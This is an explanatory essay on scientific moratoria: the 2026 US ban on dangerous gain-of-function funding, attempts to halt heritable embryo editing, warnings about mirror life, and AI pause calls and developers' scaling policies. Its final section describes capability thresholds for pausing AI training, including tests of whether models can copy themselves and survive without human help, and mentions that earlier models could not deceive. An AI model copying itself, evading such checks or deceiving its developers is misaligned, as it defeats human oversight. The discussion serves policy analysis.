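In May 2024 the White House's science office, OSTP, issued one policy to replace the separate rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that called for stricter rules.

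Two days later the NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy and stopped taking applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (NIH, *Implementation Update*). In June it ended support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest until a new policy was in place (quoted in University of Maine, *Research compliance*). Under the order, new restrictions were due within months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without any. The government published the policy in late July 2026, almost fifteen months after the order.

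U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. weakening a helpful immune response or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resist treatment or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable or more easily spread;
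5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

The ban applies only if the experiment could also have serious consequences for society, such as a surge of patients that hospitals cannot handle. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed this kind of research, concludes that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, as well as recreating the 1918 influenza virus. He welcomes both results. Work done only on computers remains eligible unless it involves a foreign institution, person or country that the government has listed as a concern.

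Research that might produce one of the seven outcomes, but does not clearly meet the definition, must go to a new independent board. The board can recommend funding only if it finds that the work will not become dangerous gain-of-function research. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which they answer no. If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

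The policy is still a condition of funding, as the NIH guidelines were in 1976. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must report risky work that somebody else pays for, but the policy does not forbid that work. The policy only encourages laboratories with no federal money to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law.

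The government gave its agencies until 18 October to set up the review board and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. There was no clear sign of either by early December. Projects that NIH has flagged remain on hold until both exist, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The temporary suspension of 2025 has therefore outlasted the researchers' pause of 2012. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also proposes replacing the government's older recombinant DNA safety guidelines with a policy for all biological hazards.

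Even some supporters of tighter control dislike the wording. In remarks reproduced in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, said officials could apply the policy in ways that ranged from "too permissive to too restrictive". His complaint is fair. Many experiments change which cells a microbe can infect, so what the ban covers depends largely on which ones officials think could seriously harm society. Under a footnote to the ban, officials should also weigh that harm against possible benefits for vaccines and drugs. Whether the government bars an experiment may therefore depend on how useful this research is, which scientists have disputed since 2011.

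The Covid-19 pandemic probably did more to bring about the ban than either of the earlier pauses did. It made many more people fear a laboratory accident, and some believed that the virus itself had come from a laboratory.

### Is the research worth the risk?

The best-supported benefit is scientific knowledge. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed thought the research had advanced understanding of pathogens, though one of the seven called the progress incremental. The ferret experiments showed that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. GAO describes two studies, from 2013 and 2015, that helped show some bat coronaviruses could infect human cells, but it classes only the 2015 study as gain-of-function research of concern. In the 2013 study, scientists isolated a natural virus from a bat, so part of this evidence did not require making a virus more dangerous.

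Whether this knowledge has led to vaccines or drugs is much less certain, and GAO's experts split four to four on the question. One supporter said the techniques had helped scientists quickly grow the Covid-19 virus in cells to test whether a vaccine worked. An opponent replied that companies develop vaccines against diseases that appear in nature, and nobody can know whether a laboratory-made strain ever will. Supporters answer that basic research often becomes useful years later. That is true, but a benefit that may come years later is hard to compare with a risk that begins when the virus is made.

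The research might also help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early. H5N1 has spread to American dairy cattle, and GAO counts 41 human cases linked to dairy herds since 2024. Scientists are checking the virus for changes that could help it spread between people, and earlier experiments may show which changes to look for. The NSABB's dissenters warned in 2012 that officials might concentrate on changes seen in a laboratory and miss different ones in the wild.

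Kawaoka argued in 2013 that "the risk exists in nature already" and that failing to study it was the real danger. Fouchier and García-Sastre likewise concluded in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that the benefits outweighed the risks because a transmissible H5N1 virus might emerge naturally. That conclusion depends on an estimate of how much the research helps. Suppose that a flu pandemic has a 1% chance of starting naturally each year, and that the research would reduce the expected harm from it by 1%. The benefit would equal removing a 0.01% annual chance of a pandemic. The research would be worthwhile only if its chance of causing an equally bad pandemic, by accident or misuse, were below 0.01% a year across all the laboratories. These figures are illustrative, but they show why critics kept asking for an independent risk assessment.

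Nearly everyone accepts that an altered virus could escape or that someone could misuse the published methods. Defenders of the research point to its strict precautions and good safety record. The NSABB found that both ferret studies were done under rigorous safety conditions, and according to a report by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), no laboratory worker was known to have caught an infection from this kind of research. But the field is small, so its good record cannot rule out a rare disaster, as was also true of the early recombinant DNA studies.

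The origin of Covid-19 is also unsettled. None of the sources GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from gain-of-function research of concern. One of GAO's experts was convinced that Covid-19 had come from such research, while another thought a laboratory accident was possible but a natural origin was also plausible. The case for caution does not depend on the origin of Covid-19, because a laboratory accident could happen in the future even if the virus came from an animal.

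Critics also argue that scientists could learn much of the same information from safer experiments, but according to one report that GAO reviewed, some knowledge was available only by this method. A safer experiment may answer one question and not another, which is a reason to judge proposals individually. ASM would rather improve laboratories than ban the research, and ASM (2026) warns that the new policy will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. At the signing of the 2025 order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya replied to this kind of argument by saying that the research does not protect anyone from pandemics and that the public should be able to refuse the risk.

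That argument is strongest for viruses that could start a pandemic, because an accident would harm people far from the laboratory who had no say in the experiment. It is much weaker for tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Yet about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, and officials also halted some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen.

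## Moratoria on editing human embryos and on mirror life, 2015–2026

The US policy of July 2026 also bars federal money for creating mirror organisms, lifeforms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which nobody can yet make. In a footnote, the U.S. Government counts creating them as a way of making a biological agent more harmful. Biologists had called for an end to work towards such organisms nineteen months earlier. From 2015, scientists had also tried to prevent anyone from making genetically edited babies until it was safe and the public accepted it. That attempt failed in 2018, when a researcher in China announced that he had already made them.

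### The calls of 2015

Genome editing means changing the DNA of a living cell at a chosen place. CRISPR, a tool that biologists adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses, made this cheap and fairly easy in the early 2010s. In most medical uses, doctors edit somatic cells, such as a patient's blood cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Heritable genome editing, also called germline editing, means editing eggs, sperm or embryos and then using them to start a pregnancy. The resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. Scientists can also edit embryos for research without starting a pregnancy, and in 2015 they disagreed about whether to allow that.

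Two appeals were published that spring, amid rumours that somebody had already edited human embryos. In March, Edward Lanphier, chairman of an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and four co-authors published an appeal in *Nature* asking scientists not to modify human embryos, even for research. Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists* quotes their worry that a public outcry "could hinder a promising area of therapeutic development". Akst's *Call for Germline Editing Moratorium* reports that Lanphier said the appeal reflected the views of the whole alliance, which had about 200 members. Companies developing somatic treatments therefore had a commercial reason to want a halt, though their safety concerns may still have been sincere.

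Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu, in *Germ-line editing*, called the reasoning seriously flawed. They pointed out that in vitro fertilisation (IVF), like many other technologies, also had unpredictable effects on future generations when doctors introduced it. Their objection is strongest against the ban on research, since an embryo that stays in the laboratory has no descendants. It is weaker against a temporary halt to pregnancies, which would give researchers time to make the effects more predictable.

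The second appeal, in *Science*, came from a group that had met in Napa, California, and included veterans of the recombinant DNA debate. They wanted scientists to strongly discourage any attempt to make edited babies while society discussed the implications, but they encouraged research on CRISPR's safety and accuracy. *Human Genetic Engineering Demands more than a Moratorium* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2015) described this as a call for a moratorium, though the group set no time limit and asked no one to sign a pledge.

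That December the American and Chinese science academies and Britain's Royal Society held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore chaired the organising committee, and Paul Berg was a member. Their statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), said it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until three conditions held:

1. Scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness.
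2. Society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate.
3. Regulators were overseeing the work.

The committee thought no proposed use yet met the first two conditions. It supported research on embryos as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy, and it wanted the ban on clinical use reconsidered regularly.

Only the *Nature* article asked researchers to give up experiments they were already doing, and it had little success. Within weeks, a Chinese team published work, done before the appeal, on edited embryos that could not have developed into babies. The summit organisers avoided the word "moratorium". They also did not say who would decide whether a project had met their conditions, so scientists could persuade themselves that their own projects had.

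### The birth of edited twins

In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whom he had edited as embryos. Their father had HIV, and the edits were meant to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus need to infect a cell. But fertility clinics already had safe ways to keep an infected father from passing on the virus, so the girls bore the risks of editing for little medical benefit. *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology* notes that Chinese guidelines reportedly already prohibited heritable editing for reproduction.

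Several scientists had known something of He's plans before he announced the births. The Associated Press reported in January 2019 that He had told Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate, about the pregnancy months earlier. Mello replied that he disapproved, but did not make the news public. Three researchers at Stanford, where He had once worked, also knew of his ambitions. The university investigated and concluded that they had not taken part and had raised concerns with him. No organisation was responsible for receiving such warnings, so a scientist who heard about the plan could object privately or go to the press, but had no obvious official to tell.

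About a year after the announcement, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. He left prison in 2022 and went back to gene-editing research.

The Hong Kong organisers said the risks were still too great for clinical trials. But *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* also quotes them as saying it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway", the steps from the laboratory to such trials. *One Week Later*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that wants a legal ban, took this as a sign that some scientists were building momentum to go ahead.

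### The 2019 proposal

In March 2019 Eric Lander, a geneticist who had helped organise the 2015 summit, and colleagues from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. The group included Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) said "a fat lot of good that did" of the 2015 summit statement, which some of the group had signed.

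The new proposal covered only editing meant to produce a child. Researchers could still edit embryos in the laboratory, and doctors could still edit patients' somatic cells. Lander and colleagues asked governments to make the commitment, whereas earlier appeals had relied on scientists. According to European Scientist's *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing*, they preferred voluntary national pledges to a treaty. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that a coordinating body, either independent or part of the World Health Organization, would support the arrangement.

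The Transmitter says the proposed moratorium would last five years, while the Los Angeles Times says it had no firm end date. Both are partly right, because the plan had two stages. At first, no country would allow any clinical use, perhaps for five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it consulted openly, the medical case was compelling and its society broadly agreed.

The NIH and the American and British academies supported the call, according to Yeager, in *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing*. Others objected for very different reasons:

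- **It would not stop a determined scientist.** BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quotes critics who doubted that a moratorium would have deterred He, since he worked secretly and against a clear consensus.
- **It was too weak.** The Center for Genetics and Society wanted a binding international prohibition and regarded a moratorium as the minimum.
- **It might close off a useful treatment.** The historian Jane Maienschein told Scientific American that the world might one day face an epidemic with no other remedy.
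- **Other tools might work better.** *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* reports that many scientists preferred to rely on journals, funders and professional bodies. Countries with strict laws, such as Australia, were unlikely to hand their authority to such groups.

The first objection is probably right about He, who had already ignored his own country's guidelines. But a scientist also needs help from people such as embryologists and hospital managers, who can more easily refuse when the government has said plainly that nobody may do the procedure. Maienschein's concern is a better argument against a permanent ban than against the 2019 plan, which let countries reconsider. Lander himself saw a case for editing when parents could not otherwise have a healthy biological child, though he was deeply sceptical of using it for enhancement.

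### Rules after the breach

No global moratorium followed. The WHO's advisory committee said that anyone who proceeded would be acting irresponsibly, but *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology* recounts that the committee did not recommend a moratorium. It asked instead for an international registry of gene-editing research. According to The Transmitter, the committee wanted journals to refuse unregistered studies and funders to require registration. However, He Jiankui had announced his results without a journal. The WHO's fuller recommendations of 2021 included a way to report suspected illegal or unethical work, which could have helped the people who heard about his plans.

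The He scandal clearly prompted China to change its law. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes six proposals that several of the country's leading ethicists published in *Nature* in May 2019, including stronger regulation, registration and monitoring. Since March 2021, anyone in China who implants an edited human embryo in a person can go to prison for up to seven years in the most serious cases. The appeals of 2015 had led to no similar law there.

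Elsewhere, many countries had already banned germline modification before the 2015 summit, as its organisers noted. In the month of the summit, the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and it renewed the ban in later budgets. These laws owed little to a voluntary moratorium. In 2020 an international commission of the science academies set out how a country might allow heritable editing, starting with serious single-gene diseases and for couples with few or no other options. The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, still called the practice unacceptable "at this time".

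In May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and two professional societies, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. The alliance had moderated its position since 2015, when Lanphier had also sought to stop laboratory research. Later in 2025, a new American company, Preventive, announced that it had about $30 million to study how to edit embryos safely. Another, Manhattan Genomics, also hoped to prevent inherited diseases by editing embryos. Both said they would start with research, which a moratorium on pregnancies would allow.

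These companies will test the scientific consensus more than He Jiankui did, because they do not depend on government grants and can openly recruit staff and look for a country that will license the procedure. Professional societies can refuse to publish or promote such work, but only a government can stop a company from offering it.

### The warning about mirror life

Many of life's molecules, including DNA and most of the building blocks of proteins, could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. Chemists can already make mirror molecules and use some in medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) distinguishes these molecules from its main concern, mirror life, which means organisms made entirely of mirror molecules. Mirror life does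 not exist and could not evolve from ordinary life, so somebody would have to build it.

In 1992, when researchers made a mirror version of a protein from HIV, two American chemists warned that escaped mirror life would have "a built-in immunity to attack" from normal life (McCarty and Moorhouse, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). The chemists told anyone who wanted to build it to consider the matter in detail first, but few people did so over the next three decades. The geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis even promoted mirror life as safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* explains that they expected it to be unable to interact with other organisms and therefore to contain itself.

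In December 2024 Church was one of 38 scientists who reached the opposite conclusion. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* with a 299-page technical report, argued that mirror bacteria would be dangerous precisely because other organisms could not interact with them properly. Their argument has five steps:

1. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. People, animals and plants might fail to notice mirror bacteria, which could then multiply inside them and kill them.
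2. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might not be able to eat them. They could spread widely in soil and water, even though they could use fewer nutrients.
3. Containment would not be reliable. Laboratories have accidents, and once somebody had made a weakened strain, others could remove its safeguards fairly easily.
4. New drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could protect whole ecosystems.
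5. The benefits would be small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They recommended that authorities not permit research with that goal and that funders not pay for it. They estimated that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away.

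Several of the signatories were giving up their own hopes of creating mirror life. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was one of four lead researchers on a US National Science Foundation grant, awarded in 2019, to design and build mirror cells. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) puts the grant at $4 million, while McCarty and Moorhouse put it at $3 million. Michael Kay, a biochemist, had also hoped to help create mirror life. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and John Glass, who also builds synthetic cells, recall starting work on a mirror cell in about 2018. They describe themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who rarely call for bans. Most of the 38 signatories were at first sceptical of the danger, which adds weight to their warning.

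### How strong is the evidence?

Nobody can test the worst case for mirror bacteria without making them. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports that an expert made this point at a British government meeting in January 2025, and it lists that year's main meetings on the subject. The Asilomar scientists faced a similar problem with animal genes in bacteria, and the risks turned out to be smaller than they had feared. The risks of mirror bacteria could also turn out to be smaller than feared.

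Researchers can still test parts of the argument safely, for example by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules or checking whether an antibiotic would fit its mirror-image target. Ireland reports that early computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work, but the evidence on immunity is less certain. Some of the sugars that help immune systems tell their own cells from foreign ones vary in handedness between species, so the body may detect mirror bacteria better than the 2024 paper suggested. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, considers this the next big question for scientists.

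Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China, builds mirror-image molecular systems. He supported the cautious approach but told Chemistry World that he did not expect anyone to make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future (*Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*). If he is right, the world has longer to prepare, but the delay would not make the organism any safer.

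Restraint can be justified even if the worst outcome is unlikely. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, two former members of the NSABB suggest a test that begins by asking whether risky research addresses a problem that must be solved to protect humanity from a serious threat. Bird flu experiments arguably pass this test, though that is disputed. There is almost no case that work on mirror bacteria does, since their main proposed use is to manufacture molecules that chemists can make in other ways. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticizes the discussion for concentrating on the dangers, but a benefit would have to be very large, and unavailable by any safer method, to justify even a small chance of irreversible harm across many species.

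### The Asilomar anniversary and official responses

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the recombinant DNA conference. The programme included biological weapons, which Baltimore had excluded in 1975. Participants wrote appeals, which they called entreaties, for others to sign. In one, quoted by Ireland, they wrote that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". No agency was waiting to adopt this entreaty, as an NIH committee had adopted the 1975 conference's statement the day after that meeting ended. Some of the entreaty's signatories wrote in Think Global Health that self-restraint by scientists would not be enough without lasting policy.

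Meetings followed in Paris and Manchester that year. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations of the *Science* paper in September 2025, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

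International bodies took up mirror life in 2026. The WHO said in February that it could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. An international group convened by a think tank is drafting recommendations for governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. The group's four leaders include the presidents of the European Research Council and of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen.

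The US funding ban of July 2026 is the firmest rule so far. It probably would not have mentioned mirror organisms without the *Science* paper, because the 1992 warning had led to no such rule and the National Science Foundation was still paying for mirror-cell research in 2019. The scientists were also lucky to publish when officials were about to tighten the policy on dangerous viruses, which they would have done anyway. Like the rest of the policy, the ban does not forbid privately funded work. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by hosts of a scientific meeting in Singapore that September, points out that no binding global prohibition exists.

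Whether a moratorium on mirror life exists depends on the definition. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion article from May 2026, says that there is one and that it has held. But Ireland found no sign of a formal moratorium that February, and Fady was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared one. Researchers have stopped pursuing a goal, with no end date or agreed procedure for resuming, and Kaan and colleagues' definition does not count that as a moratorium. The *Science* paper's signatories do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of restraint because nobody could have succeeded yet.

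### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that researchers should not set out to build a mirror organism. They disagree about how many of the earlier steps to restrict, because many of those steps are also useful for medicine.

The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make proteins in cells, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins for drugs without any living cell. It would also supply one of the most difficult missing parts of a mirror bacterium. WHO reports that some scientists think nobody should make one. Fady would rather nobody did, but told Ireland he could accept it if researchers never put it into a living organism or synthetic cell. That condition would be hard to enforce once the method was public.

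Adamala and colleagues would set the limit somewhat later. They want to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They also suggest monitoring purchases of the chemicals used to make mirror DNA. They would not restrict most research on individual mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells. The UK Government's *Mirror life*, a note on the January 2025 meeting, similarly distinguishes mirror components from anything that can copy itself.

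At a panel in Geneva, Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Swiss science diplomacy foundation, argued for narrow red lines instead of a broad framework meant to anticipate every danger (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). The Singapore hosts preferred scrutiny that increases as research gets closer to a self-copying organism. These proposals are compatible, because governments could ban making such an organism now and review the earlier steps one at a time. The argument over ribosomes is therefore a poor reason to delay the ban.

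Progress on building ordinary cells makes the matter more pressing. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported assembling SpudCell from non-living chemicals, according to The Straits Times. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell is neither mirror life nor fully alive, but a reliable recipe for building an ordinary cell would make a mirror cell much easier to build. The 2024 warning supported continuing such research, which may leave less time than it assumed.

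### Why embryo editing was harder to stop

Embryo editing was already feasible when scientists first tried to stop it. CRISPR was cheap, thousands of laboratories could use it, and IVF clinics had the embryos. Creating mirror life would require large sums of money and several major advances, which gives funders and suppliers many chances to refuse their support.

A pause is more likely to be broken when more laboratories are able to break it. If each capable laboratory has a 1% chance of doing a forbidden experiment in a given year, the chance that at least one does it is about 2% with two laboratories and about 87% with 200 (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). These figures are invented, but they show that a pause can fail even when nearly everyone observes it. They also suggest that the scientific consensus on mirror life will offer much less protection once many laboratories can build a cell.

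Embryo editing is also in greater demand than mirror life. Some parents want children free of an inherited disease, and investors hope to sell them embryo editing, whereas hardly anybody needs a mirror bacterium. Mint attributes the restraint on mirror life to five conditions: the field agreed that the harm could not be contained, no commercial money had gone into the work, the community was small, no country had staked its position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to stop. A single case cannot establish Mint's further claim that all five were necessary. Embryo editing lacked at least one of these conditions, a small community, and by 2025 it had also attracted investors.

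A breach would also have very different consequences in the two fields. He Jiankui's experiment put particular children, and possibly their descendants, at risk, but China could punish him, tighten its law and restore the prohibition. If somebody released a mirror bacterium that spread as Adamala and colleagues fear, no later rule could reverse the spread. A voluntary moratorium that fails once in a decade may be tolerable for embryo editing, but governments would need binding controls on mirror life before any laboratory is able to create a mirror bacterium.

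## AI: calls to pause and promises to pause, 2017–June 2026

In January 2017, six years before any large group of AI researchers asked for a pause, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, brought more than a hundred researchers, executives and scholars to Asilomar, the site of the biologists' best-known meeting. They endorsed 23 principles, named after Asilomar, including that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that AI able to improve itself rapidly needed strict controls. The biologists of 1975 had paused experiments to restart and a government committee ready to adopt their conclusions. The AI group had no such committee, and its members had not paused any work before the meeting and did not agree to pause any afterwards. By 2023 the institute was complaining that developers were not taking the care the principles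 called for.

In February 2019 OpenAI, a San Francisco AI laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs. It withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. It released larger versions every few months and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had published their own copy. Like the physicists of 1940, OpenAI delayed publication but continued the research, and in 2020 it announced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

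### The open letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model available, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days later, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Other AI research could continue. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, with independent auditors checking compliance, and policymakers would set up regulators and track large concentrations of computing power. The letter did not explain how to verify that training had stopped.

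The Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures on its letter by early May 2023, and the total later passed 31,000. The Decoder named Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and three researchers at Google's DeepMind among the signatories. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The biologists who signed the 1974 Berg letter were giving up their own experiments, whereas most signatories of the 2023 letter were asking other people to stop.

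The letter also cited human cloning, changes to the human germline and gain-of-function research as technologies that society had already paused. Two of these were poor precedents, since He Jiankui had produced gene-edited babies in 2018 and the US government had resumed funding gain-of-function research in 2017.

No leading developer stopped. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not call this a pause. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, the same month Musk announced his own AI company.

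In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and security. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, and in November Britain held an international summit on AI safety. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The letter probably helped make the subject respectable. Within ten weeks, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. Some later measures also resembled the letter's proposals. However, the European Union had proposed its AI law in 2021, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed officials independently of the letter, so it is hard to name a rule that would not exist without it. The letter may even have harmed later appeals by showing that companies could ignore one with few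 consequences.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the pause would have been pointless even if everyone had observed it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in favour of slowing down, Amodei (2026) writes that the question in 2023 was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares trying to learn from them how to control dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

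This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it does not address the rest of the letter. Governments could have set up regulators and auditors in 2023 without a dangerous model to study, and Amodei now counts time for public debate as a benefit of slowing down. He was also running one of the companies that the signatories asked to pause.

### Promises to pause later

Developers instead promised to stop training or releasing a model if it crossed a capability threshold before its safeguards were ready. This answers Amodei's objection, because the pause begins only when there is something dangerous to work on.

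Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, just before the six months requested in the letter would have ended. ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, helped write it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

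Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs. It placed its existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. To test for the second ability, Anthropic planned to set a model tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would set off the alarm. Anthropic would then follow these steps:

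1. If the security measures for the next level were ready, it would switch them on and continue training.
2. If they were not ready, it would pause training and study the risk.
3. If the test had been too sensitive, it would write a better one and continue.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
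5. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them.

Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning before a model became dangerous. It would test a model each time the model's effective compute, roughly the computing power used in training adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to have the tests trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if the warning would first come at 100 units, the danger would begin at 600. A test at 99 units would find nothing, but the next would come at 396, well before the danger. The sixfold gap was partly a guess. Anthropic (2026), in its history of the policy, acknowledges that its methods could not predict such a gap with confidence, and the company dropped the figure in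 October 2024.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe with AI. The plan was more detailed than the biologists' plan in 1974, particularly about when work could resume. But it covered only Anthropic and had not yet led to a pause. Anthropic would also run the tests, interpret the results and decide whether to change the policy, even though it would lose money by pausing.

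OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which rated models from low to critical on four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would develop one further only if the risk was high or lower.

OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to "halt further development" of a model with critical abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. That clause alone would let work restart once OpenAI had written the specifications, but another passage required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk during development. One critical ability was self-improvement, which a model would have if, for example, it cut the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of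 its 2024 length and kept up that pace for several months.

Anthropic's promise had some effect without a pause. The possibility of one gave the safety staff a deadline. In May 2025 the company could no longer rule out that its newest model would help people make biological weapons, so it switched on its level 3 protections, which included filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something very similar to the policy.

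### Anthropic drops its commitment, February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and removed the promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*).

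Anthropic described a collective-action problem, but Karnofsky doubts that the problem was a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If those companies prefer a race to a joint pause, one company's promise to pause cannot persuade them to join one.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. It said the thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. The company also expected to be unable to put the safeguards for later levels in place. It cited a report in which RAND, a US research institute, called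 security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

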